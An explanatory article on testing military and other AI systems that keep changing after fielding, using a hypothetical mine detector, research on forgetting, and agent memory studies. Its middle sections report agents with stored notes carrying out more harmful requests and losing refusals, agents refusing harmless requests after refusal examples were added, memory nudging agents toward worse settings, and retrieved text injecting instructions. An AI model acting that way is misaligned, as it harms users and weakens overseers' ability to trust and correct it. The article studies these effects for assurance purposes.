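# Testing AI systems that keep changing after delivery: merging development, operational, acceptance and post-deployment tests

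## What are the separate kinds of testing, and why were they kept apart?

Test and evaluation measures what a system can do and judges whether that is good enough for the job. For large technical systems, and above all for weapons, different organisations do this work in separate phases: developmental testing during design, operational testing with typical users, acceptance testing at delivery, and post-deployment testing once the system is in service. This arrangement developed for manufactured hardware, whose design stays fixed between modifications. AI systems can change after delivery through retraining, software updates or accumulated experience, so the version in use may differ from the one the testers examined. The main proposed remedy is continuous assessment, which runs from design through service, with each stage building on the results of earlier ones. Most of the debate comes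 from the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon).

### One mine detector, four tests

Suppose the US Army orders a vehicle-mounted detector that signals whether the route ahead is mined. A radar scans the ground, and a model trained on earlier scans classifies each echo as coming from a mine or a harmless object. The detector would go through the standard American testing steps.

Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specification. The Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, contrasts it with the later operational trial. Contractors and government testers both take part, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Testing starts with components in the laboratory and moves up to the whole system. The National Academies' *Acceptance and Testing* notes that conditions are generally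 benign and that the developer's own staff operate the equipment. Engineers would test the detector's antenna on a bench, then drive the vehicle down prepared lanes with dummy mines at known depths, count the finds, and redesign if the count fell short.

Operational testing checks whether the system does its job in the field. US law, as quoted in GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), defines it as a field test, under realistic conditions, of a weapon's effectiveness and suitability "for use in combat by typical military users". Effectiveness is how well those users can accomplish the mission with the weapon. Suitability is whether they can keep it in use, which covers reliability, maintenance, transport and safety. An independent test agency runs the trial. Ordinary soldiers now drive the detector at night, over wet ruts and scrap metal, against a team that hides its mines as an enemy would.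 A detector that met every specification can still fail here, for instance by raising so many false alarms that crews stop trusting it. The test vehicles traditionally come from a small first production batch, and the test precedes the decision on whether to begin full-rate production. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the Air Force's developmental and operational testing as two phases that do not overlap, with an aircraft that fails its operational test going back to developmental testing.

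Acceptance testing is the buyer's check that a delivered product meets the contract. The contracting officer, who acts for the government in the purchase, is responsible for it. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard clause *Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996), the contractor inspects the goods first, and the government may then test them before accepting. An inspector might run each detector over a short calibration lane and check its software version. The government can reject a unit that does not conform or make the contractor correct it. Acceptance transfers ownership, as the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul* provides, and payment depends on it. Afterwards the government can reopen the matter only for latent defects, fraud or gross mistakes amounting to fraud, unless the contract gives it further rights such as a warranty. Although acceptance is usually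 listed third, the Army would normally accept the first batch before operational testers drive it, and go on accepting new batches for years. A product can also pass acceptance without being useful. For example, a detector that cannot find plastic mines still conforms if the contract mentions only metal ones.

Post-deployment testing covers any measurement or re-test after the system enters service. Crews log misses and breakdowns, the programme office studies the logs, and a service test agency may run a follow-on trial, all to decide whether to repair, modify or withdraw the equipment. This phase has always had the weakest mandate. In the National Academies' account of Air Force practice, testing and development end when a system reaches "full operational capability", the point at which it can perform all its intended missions, often years after first fielding. In 1997 military officials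 told GAO that the Pentagon's independent test office had no authority to require follow-on trials once full-rate production had begun. If no trial is held after that point, a patrol may be the first to discover that an enemy has switched to plastic mines.

### Why different people run them

The best-known reason for the separation is that developers should not grade their own work. In the early 1980s, the Pentagon official in charge of operational testing reported to the under secretary responsible for developing the weapons. *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons* (Asman, 1983), written for the Heritage Foundation, described this conflict of interest. GAO's June 1983 testimony, *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*, warned that the Pentagon was fielding major weapons with "little or no knowledge of their actual performance capabilities". The Pentagon's reports to Congress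 left out test results and known weaknesses.

GAO later told Congress that a check test of the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, begun in November 1981, found that the contractor had not corrected earlier faults. The prototype was in such poor shape that the Army abandoned its independent reliability tests. According to GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983), the contractor and the project manager ran some reliability tests together instead. The Army planned no independent reliability tests until production units were available.

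By then, newspapers were regularly reporting failed weapons tests, and many of the stories came from Pentagon insiders. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* describes how Senator David Pryor's staff met some of these insiders and drafted an amendment creating a test office outside the purchasing bureaucracy. Its director would approve test plans, oversee the trials and report directly to the Secretary of Defense and Congress, before the services could edit the findings. Pryor compared the existing arrangement to students writing, supervising and grading their own exam. Pentagon leaders and the arms industry objected. The Senate backed the office by 91 votes to 5, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), and President Reagan signed the measure into law on 24 September 1983.

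The new office monitored a $54 million series of tests of the Sergeant York gun under battlefield conditions. Time magazine reported that the gun's radar could not locate even hovering helicopters. The Secretary of Defense cancelled the programme in 1985, after the Pentagon had paid $1.8 billion for 65 guns.

The 13 weapon programmes that GAO examined in 1997 are better evidence of the office's everyday value than a single cancellation. In those programmes, the office's involvement made tests more thorough and more realistic. For example, the Air Force saw no need to test a mass parachute drop from its C-17 transport before full production, but the office insisted. The tests showed that the wake of aircraft in close formation could make parachutes oscillate or collapse. Even so, the office could not stop the Pentagon from producing a weapon that had failed, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*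 (2026) found that staff cuts in 2025 had reduced the office's capacity for oversight.

Cost was another reason to keep the phases apart. A realistic trial needs troops, ranges, ammunition and convincing imitations of enemy equipment, and GAO's 1983 testimony reported shortages of electronic threat simulators and aerial targets. It makes sense to hold one such trial late, after cheap laboratory tests have removed the obvious faults.

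Manufacturing, however, is a reason to test before production begins. Fixing a flaw in a drawing takes some engineering time, but fixing it in 500 finished detectors means bringing back 500 vehicles. The National Academies cite this risk as the origin of the Pentagon's practice of judging a design before committing to production. In practice, programmes often did not follow that order. When the Pentagon developed and produced a major weapon at the same time, it typically began production without the operational tests most critical to judging mission performance, according to GAO's *Production Of Some Major Weapon Systems Began With Only Limited Operational Test*.

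### Doubts older than machine learning

All of this assumes that the test article, the exact version tested, still represents the product that troops receive. That assumption was sometimes false for hardware too. Engineers made more than 50 design changes to the Javelin anti-tank missile after its first operational test in 1993. The Army considered technical tests sufficient and planned no new operational test until 1998, over a year into full production. GAO reports that the independent office demanded one before the 1997 production decision, and that the result gave added confidence that the changes had done no harm. The office also had soldiers carry the missiles a representative distance before firing. Some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube, and the Army traced the fault to the wiring of a restraining pin.

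Reformers were questioning the division by the mid-1990s. In 1995 the Secretary of Defense started initiatives to combine tests and coordinate the phases more closely. The fullest early case for change is the National Research Council's *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006), which concerns systems built in increments. The Pentagon fields a basic version of such a system and adds capabilities in stages, so there is no finished form to test at the end. The Council's committee wanted testing to become a continuous process of experiment and learning, with field data from each version feeding the design and testing of the next. Full operational trials would be practical only at major upgrades. In between, evaluators would combine component tests, more realistic developmental tests and the judgement of engineers and users. The committee wrote that the distinction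 between developmental and operational testing "will have to be reconsidered".

The committee cited evidence that the average time to first failure was typically two to four times shorter in operational tests than in developmental tests. It also cited a Defense Science Board finding from 2000 that 80 percent of recent Army systems brought to operational test had failed to reach even half of their required reliability. These figures show that realistic trials catch faults that laboratory tests miss, and the committee kept operational testing as the only way to verify that a system works in the field. But they also show that faults were surfacing when they were most expensive to fix. The committee thought incentives were partly to blame, since the funding system penalised programmes whose problems appeared early, and managers responded by testing under conditions where the equipment would do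 well.

Testing late is even less useful for software. The National Academies observe that by the time a large information system is mature enough to test, its users may need something else, and the tester may have to evaluate it against a requirement that everyone knows is obsolete.

Defenders of the separation explain the late failures differently. The Stimson Center points to the F-35 fighter, which had 871 open deficiencies in 2020, and blames a needlessly complex design and an unrealistic schedule that pushed the aircraft into operational testing before it was ready. Defenders also argue that operational testers who join the development work acquire a stake in the outcome, so the programme loses its neutral examiner. That is a good reason not to merge the staffs, but a much weaker one against sharing data between them or making early tests harsher, which is most of what the 2006 committee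 recommended.

### Why a good average is not dependability

Dependability, a term from computer engineering, is a system's ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust. It has several attributes. Reliability means the system keeps delivering correct service, and availability means it is ready when someone needs it. Safety means it has no catastrophic consequences for users or their surroundings. Integrity means it is not improperly altered, and maintainability means it is easy to repair and modify.

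A single score covers little of this. If the mine detector found 950 of 1,000 dummy mines, it would score 95 percent. But that average could combine 891 of 900 found in dry sand with 59 of 100 found in wet clay, and a patrol on a clay road would then have a detector that misses about four mines in ten. The score also doesn't measure how often the detector is in the workshop or whether anyone has tampered with its software. Even if the detector found 99 percent of mines in every soil, it would have about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of missing at least one on a route with 50 mines, assuming misses are independent.

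The National Research Council recommended that testers not only estimate typical performance but also look for failures at the "edge of the envelope", the most stressful conditions in which a system can barely succeed. Analysts list the wartime conditions that testers cannot control, such as terrain, weather and enemy tactics, estimate the range of each, and use simulation to pick out the hardest feasible combinations. Evaluators can then interpolate from results at the edge to estimate performance in milder conditions, which is safer than extrapolating from easy trials to hard ones. The method works only for conditions that the analysts thought to list. The National Academies consider it certain that fielded AI models will encounter situations absent from their training data.

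### Five kinds of system

How long any of these results stays informative depends on what can change after fielding. The detector could take five forms.

| Kind of system | What changes in service | The mine detector in this form |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing in the model | The same scan gives the same signal years later, though soils and mines may differ |
| Retrained in batches | The model's parameters, at intervals and away from the field | Patrols send back recordings; engineers retrain the model, test it and release a new version |
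| Updated by its vendor | Whatever the supplier alters, on the supplier's schedule | The company replaces the classifier overnight, perhaps with only a short release note |
| Learning online | The model's parameters, during use | Crews' corrections adjust the model on each vehicle, and the vehicles drift apart |
| Accumulating memory | Stored records, while the parameters stay fixed | The detector saves past false alarms and consults them before it signals |

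The last four are learning systems when the changes come from data, though a vendor's update may also be an ordinary software repair. One product can fit more than one category. The National Academies describe batch retraining in the most detail. Equipment in the field records what the model encountered, engineers retrain the model on the new data, and evaluators check the result under both old and new conditions. This gives evaluators a distinct version to test before each release, but online learning may not leave a pause for testing.

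Changes to a system's memory are the easiest to overlook. Two detectors with identical parameters can give different signals over the same patch of ground after patrolling different roads for six months. An inspector who compared only their parameter files would miss this difference.

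## Why do test results lapse when a system goes on learning?

Testers can only infer from a test how the fielded product will perform. They run one version of the mine detector over a few hundred chosen lanes, count its finds and false alarms, and conclude that other detectors will do about as well on untested roads.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, take this reasoning apart. Justified confidence needs a claim (say, that the detector finds mines on unpaved roads), evidence that bears on the claim, and an argument that connects the two. The argument has to establish four matches between test and field:

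- The test article matches the system in use.
- The test conditions match those in the field.
- The sampled cases represent the cases left out.
- The measures capture what users need to know.

Any of these can fail. Retraining can replace the article that was tested. An enemy can change the conditions by switching to plastic mines. The detector's errors may cluster on a kind of ground that the testers never sampled, or the testers may report a percentage that isn't what a patrol needs to know. All four can fail with ordinary equipment too, as the Javelin's 50 design changes showed. An engineer decided on each of those changes, but when a system learns, the match can fail after the test without anyone having decided anything.

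### A frozen detector can mislead too

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, gives an example in which the model never changes. A machine travels ahead of troops and reports whether a route is free of mines. Its testers try it on 100 routes with mines and 100 without. It recognises 99 of the mined routes (99 percent sensitivity) and passes 95 of the clear ones (95 percent specificity), so it is right on 194 of the 200 routes, or 97 percent.

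Troops who hear a warning want to know how likely it is that there really is a mine. In the test, 99 of the 104 warnings were right, about 95 percent. But half the test routes had mines, and half of all real routes do not. If one route in ten has mines, then out of 1,000 routes the machine gives 99 correct warnings on the 100 mined ones and 45 false alarms on the 900 clear ones. A warning is now right 99 times in 144, or 69 percent. If only one route in a hundred has mines, 10,000 routes produce 99 correct warnings and 495 false alarms, and a warning is right 17 percent of the time. In general, with sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and a share *p* of routes with mines:

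P(mine | warning) = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

Porter and colleagues call this figure the system's accuracy, but it is only the chance that a warning is right. The share of all verdicts that are correct stays at about 95 percent whether mines are common or rare. A commander who watched only that share would see nothing wrong when mines became rare, even though five warnings in six were false and crews were learning to ignore them. The all-clear becomes safer, with about one cleared route in 9,400 hiding a mine when mines are rare, compared with one in 860 when they are common.

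This failure is easy to fix if testers publish sensitivity and specificity separately, because anyone can then redo the calculation with the local rate of mines. Where nobody knows the true rate, Porter and colleagues advise working through a range of rates. This works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they may not if the soil is wetter than in the trials or the mines contain less metal. Such a change is drift in the ordinary sense, and recalculating won't correct for it, so someone has to measure sensitivity and specificity again.

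*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls the general problem "evidence decay". A system that deserved a favourable verdict at release stops deserving it because its surroundings have changed, even though it would still pass all its release tests.

### How learning changes the test article

Suppose engineers now retrain the detector on recordings of plastic mines. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors on the new recordings. The same parameters hold what the model learned earlier about metal mines, and unless the engineers mix in old recordings, training does nothing to limit errors on metal mines. The detector can therefore get better at detecting plastic mines while it gets worse at detecting metal ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and *CapTrack* (2026) traces the literature on it back to 1989.

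How much a model forgets varies widely. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) collects earlier findings on language models, the text-trained models behind chatbots. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, further training lowered scores by about 2 percent in one study (Fernando and colleagues, 2024) and about 10 percent in another (Luo and colleagues, 2025). Kotha and colleagues (2024) found that the old ability often survives, but the retrained model misidentifies the task and so fails to use it. That finding may help engineers repair the model, but it doesn't help a patrol that is relying on the lost ability.

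Findings differ somewhat on whether careful training avoids the loss. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), standard retraining taught the new task but sharply eroded old ones, while taking smaller steps protected the old tasks but limited learning of the new one. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), by contrast, well-chosen settings gave similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting, though poor settings still did severe damage and a larger model did not remove the problem. In both papers the loss depends on choices made during training, so a tester can't assume that it is small. It may also go unnoticed. According to *CapTrack*, most earlier studies checked only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in real use.

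The system's own outputs also influence which field data are available for retraining. Crews drive the routes that the detector clears and avoid the ones it flags. Unless somebody digs up the flagged routes, nobody learns which warnings were false, and the next training set contains little data from those routes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same loop in lending, where a bank that uses a model to approve loans later has repayment data only for the loans it approved. Over several rounds of retraining, a group can gradually disappear from the training data.

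*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) expresses this mathematically. Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data the model receives in use. Engineers retrain on data from D(θ) and get new parameters θ′. But deploying the new model changes the distribution again, to D(θ′), so the engineers have fitted the model to a distribution that its deployment has altered. An enemy would make this worse for the mine detector by laying more of the kinds of mine that the latest version misses.

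Online learning adds another difficulty, because there may soon be no single article to test. Once crews' corrections have made fifty detectors differ from one another, a trial of one is weak evidence about the other 49. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) considers a network of satellites that learn both from their surroundings and from one another. The number of possible tests grows exponentially with the number of satellites, since their combinations matter too. Porter and colleagues, who advise against fielding such systems for now, suggest a fallback in which units run simple checks often, experts run detailed ones less often, and the programme periodically realigns every unit through a formally tested upgrade. Realignment restores a common test article but loses any local learning that the upgrade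 leaves out.

### When only the memory changes

The best experimental evidence comes from studies of memory in AI agents, programs in which a model uses tools such as a web browser to pursue a goal over many steps. Many agents save notes on finished tasks and add the relevant ones to the model's instructions for similar tasks, without changing the model's parameters.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent work through a set of software repairs for three rounds and save the strategies it found. The agent refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4 percent with the saved strategies. The success rate of the harmful requests rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

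In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with stored notes from harmless tasks only. All seven then carried out more harmful requests on all three benchmarks. In the browser tests, the share that OpenAI's GPT-4o carried out rose from 37 to 51 percent. To check whether longer instructions alone caused the increase, the team replaced the notes with harmless detail of the same length. GPT-4o's figure fell back to 38 percent, and the four other models in this comparison also returned to roughly their starting levels or below, so the content of the notes caused the increase. The notes recorded how to finish tasks but never when to decline one. Adding examples of refusals made the agents more cautious, but they then turned down harmless requests as well.

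Memory can also affect work unrelated to safety refusals. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models professional tasks along with irrelevant notes about the user's private life. In one scenario, a user who likes to skim novels asks for a large merger of product catalogues, and the agent selects a quick validation instead of a thorough one. The models changed 38 to 83 percent of the critical settings to worse values when given these notes, compared with 5 to 12 percent when given neutral ones. These are not rates for everyday use, because the team repeatedly rewrote its scenarios to make the effect as large as possible. But they show that a few harmless stored sentences can change what an agent does in an unrelated job.

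*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that an agent whose compliance with safety rules falls by 1 percent per generation loses about 40 percent of it after 50 generations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), although no single step is large enough to raise an alarm. The calculation assumes a steady decline. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, most of the damage came early and persisted, and safety fell further in longer runs. A tester who compared each version only with the one before would miss a slow decline, and one who stopped testing after the first week might miss later losses.

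Newer models have replaced most of the models in these experiments and may handle their notes better. The percentages are therefore dated, but any agent that consults stored notes can change in this way.

### Eight assumptions behind standard tests

Richard and colleagues asked how far established military test methods could cope with such agents. They focused on command and control, which means directing forces in an operation, and where the Pentagon announced an AI "Agent Network" in June 2026. The team screened 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the document made clear what the practice examines, at which stage, and against what criterion. They then identified what each method assumes about the system being tested, keeping an assumption only if the method's description stated or directly implied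 it. About a dozen expert interviews helped to qualify the findings. Eight assumptions remained, and the team concluded that agents weaken all of them.

| Assumption | What testers rely on | Why agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | An agent devises new actions as it works |
| Specifiable inputs | They know the kinds of input when they design the test | An agent picks its own sources, and a retrieved text may contain instructions |
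| Fixed connections | The tools and platforms linked to the system stay as tested | New tools and helper agents can join after certification |
| Repeatability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small early differences grow |
| Evidence currency | Results hold until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour under the same version number |
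| Stable objective | The goal stays fixed from test design through execution | An agent reorders priorities, and a misread order can look like good judgement |
| Composability | Parts that pass separately behave predictably together | Agents exchange free text, and sound parts can contradict each other |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | Opaque, shifting and fast behaviour reduces both |

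Two of the study's scenarios illustrate this. In one, an agent that allocates forces proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes withdrawing the main attack's screening unit an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts proposals by type would file both under "reassign a unit" and might examine only the harmless one. In the other scenario, three helper agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound on its own, but the plans are based on different timetables, and the conflict appears only when the coordinating agent combines them.

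The study has clear limits, most of which it states. Classified programmes may already deal with some of these gaps, and public documents contain little about the informal habits of experienced testers. The team found its interviewees through personal contacts. Most importantly, it ran no tests, but inferred the weaknesses by comparing descriptions of methods with descriptions of agents. The review identifies where test results might fail to predict behaviour in the field, but not how often they do.

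### Evidence currency

Experiments elsewhere count most directly against the fifth assumption in the table, that old results still apply. Richard and colleagues define this as assuming that test evidence remains good "until a declared change to the configuration triggers revalidation". Programmes protect the assumption by freezing the model, controlling versions, and testing again after defined changes. The last two depend on an event such as a new release, which raises the version number and starts the regression tests.

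Richard and colleagues describe a naval case in which no such event occurs. An agent maintains a picture of the ships and aircraft around a task group and decides which radars and sonars to query. When the watch changes, the relieving officer inherits the picture, which mixes observations with the agent's inferences from them, without labelling which is which. If the agent guesses on Monday that a contact is a fishing boat, Wednesday's watch could mistake that guess for a sighting. The stored observations and inferences affect what the agent does next, and none of them existed on the day of the test. Yet the software and its version number are the same, so nothing obliges anyone to test again. The navy could freeze the agent's memory, but then it would lose the continuity between watches that it wanted the agent to provide.

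According to Richard and colleagues, regression practice offers no method for testing a system whose behaviour has changed while its configuration has not. Monitoring doesn't fill the gap either, because most of it tracks the data that enter a system and not what an agent then does. A stricter definition of configuration would help. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, treats evidence as valid only for the configuration, conditions and period that produced it. It lists ten items to record, including prompts, tools, permissions and memory, and a model's version number covers only one of the ten.

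*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a civilian study, tested whether test results stay current when the buyer has no control over changes to the system. In September 2025, Facchini asked four commercial language models to decide how much to invest in a start-up, varying the founder's name and university. A year later, Facchini could repeat the test in the same way on only one model, because the providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the service used for the first test.

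The surviving model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a fixed date in its name, which should mean it was frozen. Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts as the year before. Taken together, the nine measured biases had changed by more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.005). The advantage for founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage for French names vanished. Another repeat five weeks later showed no detectable change, which suggests that the shift over the year was more than noise between runs.

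The evidence is limited. Under the strictest test, the overall pattern of biases changed significantly, but no single bias did. The 2025 records do not show which model answered, and Facchini can't tell whether the provider changed the way it runs the model or swapped the model itself. The old result also kept some value, because every model in every round favoured elite universities, and only the size and form of that bias changed. In DeepSeek's case, the 2025 model mostly gave elite founders larger sums, while its 2026 successor mostly funded them more often. An auditor of the 2026 model who relied on the first result would have looked for the bias mainly in the size of the sums.

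### Doesn't ordinary software change as well?

Conventional software also changes after it has been tested, and engineers have long experience with this. A patch that repairs one fault can cause another, so they rerun old tests before each release. Some fields go further and assume that evidence expires unless someone shows otherwise. Under DO-330, an aviation standard for the software tools used to build and check aircraft systems, approval lapses when relevant circumstances change unless the applicant shows that it still holds, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). Batch retraining fits the routine of retesting before release fairly well, since each new model is a release.

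The routine is harder to apply when the system changes without a release. Lanus and colleagues examine the "Vee" model, a standard systems engineering scheme that pairs each level of a design with its own tests. The model allows for repairs in service but not for behaviour that changes through learning. When the ground station sends new code to one of their satellites, the operators know when and how the code changed, so they can run the old tests along with new ones for the altered code. When the same satellite learns something in orbit, the operators don't know when its behaviour changed or what changed.

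Retraining also differs from patching in how far a change can reach. A programmer who alters the routine that converts radar units can look up which other routines use it and concentrate the tests there, though patches do sometimes break distant parts of a program. No such lookup is possible for a trained model, because all its answers depend on shared parameters and a small change in the training data can alter its behaviour anywhere. Shao and colleagues found that models which trained themselves on coding problems became less safe when they faced harmful requests of other kinds. An agent that practised operating a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions that it had refused before. Porter and colleagues warn that adding training data to correct a fault may not correct it, and may disrupt good behaviour that had been stable.

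Engineers who retrain the mine detector for wet clay therefore also need to repeat their regression tests on sand and gravel, with metal and plastic mines. Even if the detector passes them all, the results cover only the abilities that someone thought to test. If the detector learned online or had a growing memory, the engineers would also have to decide when to run the tests, because there would be no release date to schedule them around.

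## Should a fielded system be allowed to learn at all?

The simplest way to deal with a system that changes without a release is to forbid such changes. In 2020, Porter and colleagues advised the Pentagon not to pursue, for the time being, systems that alter their decision-making in response to what they encounter during operations. They considered the usual name, continuous learning, a misnomer because such a system changes continuously, but any change may improve it, make no difference or make it worse.

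### The 2020 advice

One argument against letting a fielded system learn is the extra testing it requires. After every change, somebody has to confirm that the new behaviour is an improvement and rerun the regression tests. If a mine detector adjusted itself on every patrol, its crew would have to check it on a test lane after every patrol.

Porter and colleagues also doubted that such a system would learn much. Their example is OpenAI Five, a set of programs trained to play the team video game Dota 2. The programs needed 10,000 years of play to reach a level that a person typically reaches in 10,000 hours, almost 9,000 times as much practice. OpenAI could run simulated matches much faster than real time, but a vehicle on a road gains only one hour of experience per hour. More efficient methods might have cut the total by a factor of two or three. Even then, Porter and colleagues estimated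 that learning would be eight to ten orders of magnitude too slow to be useful in real time. That gap implies that useful learning would have to happen within ten seconds to half an hour, roughly the length of a firefight.

They recommended batch retraining across the whole fleet instead, with a separate test of each new version. Before retraining, people would check the field recordings and keep those that show a new tactic or threat. A recording of a mine that one crew encounters would then help improve every detector, whereas online learning would improve only the detector that encountered it. The equipment must log its own inputs and outputs, because a soldier's note that the road was "wet" could describe many conditions that affect the model differently.

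Batch retraining is useful only if it is quick enough, so the team wanted testers to measure its speed. The testers would give a developer a fixed amount of data, time and money to teach the system something new, then check both the new skill and the old ones.

However, testers do not decide what the Pentagon buys, so the team offered the three-tier fallback described earlier in case somebody insisted on online learning. It copies how armed forces periodically recertify human operators. The unit's own diagnostic would show only whether a few critical behaviours were still within set limits. A specialist at battalion level, probably a contractor's field representative, would run the more detailed checks between the programme's formal upgrades.

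The unit's check would be weak by itself. Suppose a crew buries 20 dummy mines and passes any detector that finds at least 18. A detector whose true detection rate had fallen from 95 to 80 percent would still pass about one time in five. A second check would probably catch the decline, but the crew might have driven a mined road in between. The crew would also be limited to the dummy mines and soil it had available, so the scheme needs the specialist.

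### What aviation regulators accept

Civil aviation regulators are similarly cautious. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) released its first plan for AI in aircraft in 2024, according to AIN's *FAA Publishes First Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing.

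A manufacturer of learned AI may record data in flight, retrain the model on the ground and issue an update, but it must assure the safety of each new version. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often manufacturers can issue updates, and wants methods that scale the work to the revision. With learning AI, nobody can qualify each version, so the manufacturer would have to show that the learning process itself is safe. The FAA treats this as a research topic and suggests that such systems may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or recurrent certification, which would resemble the Pentagon team's fallback.

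The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets its limits by training method and by the harm a failure could do. Its March 2024 guidance covers supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and begins to cover unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled ones. EASA would at first keep supervised models out of the two most safety-critical classes of airborne software. It would accept unsupervised models only in a much less critical class.

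In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes as the first step in a longer rulemaking task. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a further issue of its guidance for comment, adding reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and operations in which the human user may be absent. Neither addition permits a system to learn in flight, since engineers can train a model by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it.

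EASA (2026) summarised its approach for a conference in September 2026 and included no separate category for models that learn in service. It listed configuration control among the evidence it expects, and suggested that authorities ask how an operator would detect drift after deployment. A model that changed itself between flights would be hard to reconcile with configuration control.

These positions are less persuasive for weapons than for airliners. An aviation regulator that waits for better methods loses only the benefits of the new technology, because autopilots do not face an opponent that adapts to defeat them. An army that waits may find that its enemy has already worked out how to beat the old version.

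### Opponents who adapt

OpenAI Five illustrates this danger too. In its first game against professional players in 2018, it did well early on, but before the game ended the players had worked out how it behaved and found a strategy that consistently beat it. A retrained version defeated the world champions 2–0 the following year. OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days, and some players learned to beat it consistently.

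Porter and colleagues concluded that testers should compare how quickly an opponent can find a weakness with how quickly the programme can release a tested remedy. The opponent has an advantage because whoever retrains the mine detector must check that it still finds all the old mines, while an enemy designing a decoy to fool it has no old abilities to protect. For attacks that use deceptive inputs, the team therefore recommended a separate protective layer that engineers could update quickly without changing the certified model.

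Advocates of "software-defined defence" want much faster change throughout. In this approach, software determines what a weapon can do, while the hardware underneath changes slowly. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Munich research institute fortiss, describes a "lifecycle paradox" in which armed forces buy platforms on a timescale of decades, but the software and AI models on them must change within days or hours.

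Their evidence from the war in Ukraine supports a slower pace than that. They report that the ability to revise software and update autonomous systems quickly can influence the fighting within months rather than years, and cite AI navigation for drones as an example. This is a general observation, not a record of how often any particular drone was updated. A programme with months to spare can retrain a model, test it and hold a short field trial, while one with only hours could do little more than run automated checks. Even the European Union's fast-fielding fund, AGILE, aims to get technology to the armed forces in one to three years.

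Sofia and colleagues also expect the methods for approving rapid updates to take time to develop. They propose demonstrating incremental certification between 2027 and 2029 and testing the whole approach under real operational conditions by 2030. fortiss offers to be a technical partner in this work, so it has a stake in the programme it recommends.

Frequent updates do not require online learning. OpenAI retrained its programs between matches, and software-defined defence mostly calls for a faster version of the same routine. Online learning has a clearer advantage when a unit is cut off. If jamming blocks all updates for two weeks and a patrol meets a new kind of mine on the first day, the detector on its vehicle can adapt only by learning locally.

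### Letting a component change inside fixed limits

Engineers can compromise between freezing a component and trusting whatever it learns. They can let it change but add a simpler program, called a guard or runtime monitor, that checks its actions as they happen and overrides any that break a safety rule. The guard does not learn, so engineers can verify it once by conventional means.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, make the case for guards by showing how little testing can establish by itself. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about one half. More generally, if every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, then

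P(no failure in the next *m* hours) = *n* / (*n* + *m*)

The most dangerous failures in commercial aircraft must occur less often than about once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

Engineers normally close this gap by understanding the design. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers examine a design and are 95 percent confident that it contains no faults, *n* hours without failure are enough to predict another 10*n*. They consider this kind of understanding currently infeasible for machine learning, because a model's behaviour comes from training and its inner workings are opaque.

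The paper's argument also applies to frozen models, but learning makes the problem worse. All these predictions assume that the future will resemble the past, and the paper lists software updates and accumulated state among the things that can break that assumption. By the formula, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. If it then learns something that could affect any of its behaviour, a cautious tester would have to reset *n* to zero. After one more hour without failure, its chance of surviving the next 1,000 would be only about one in a thousand. This is the worst case, since most changes leave much of a system's behaviour intact, but a tester who can't see what changed can't easily rule it out.

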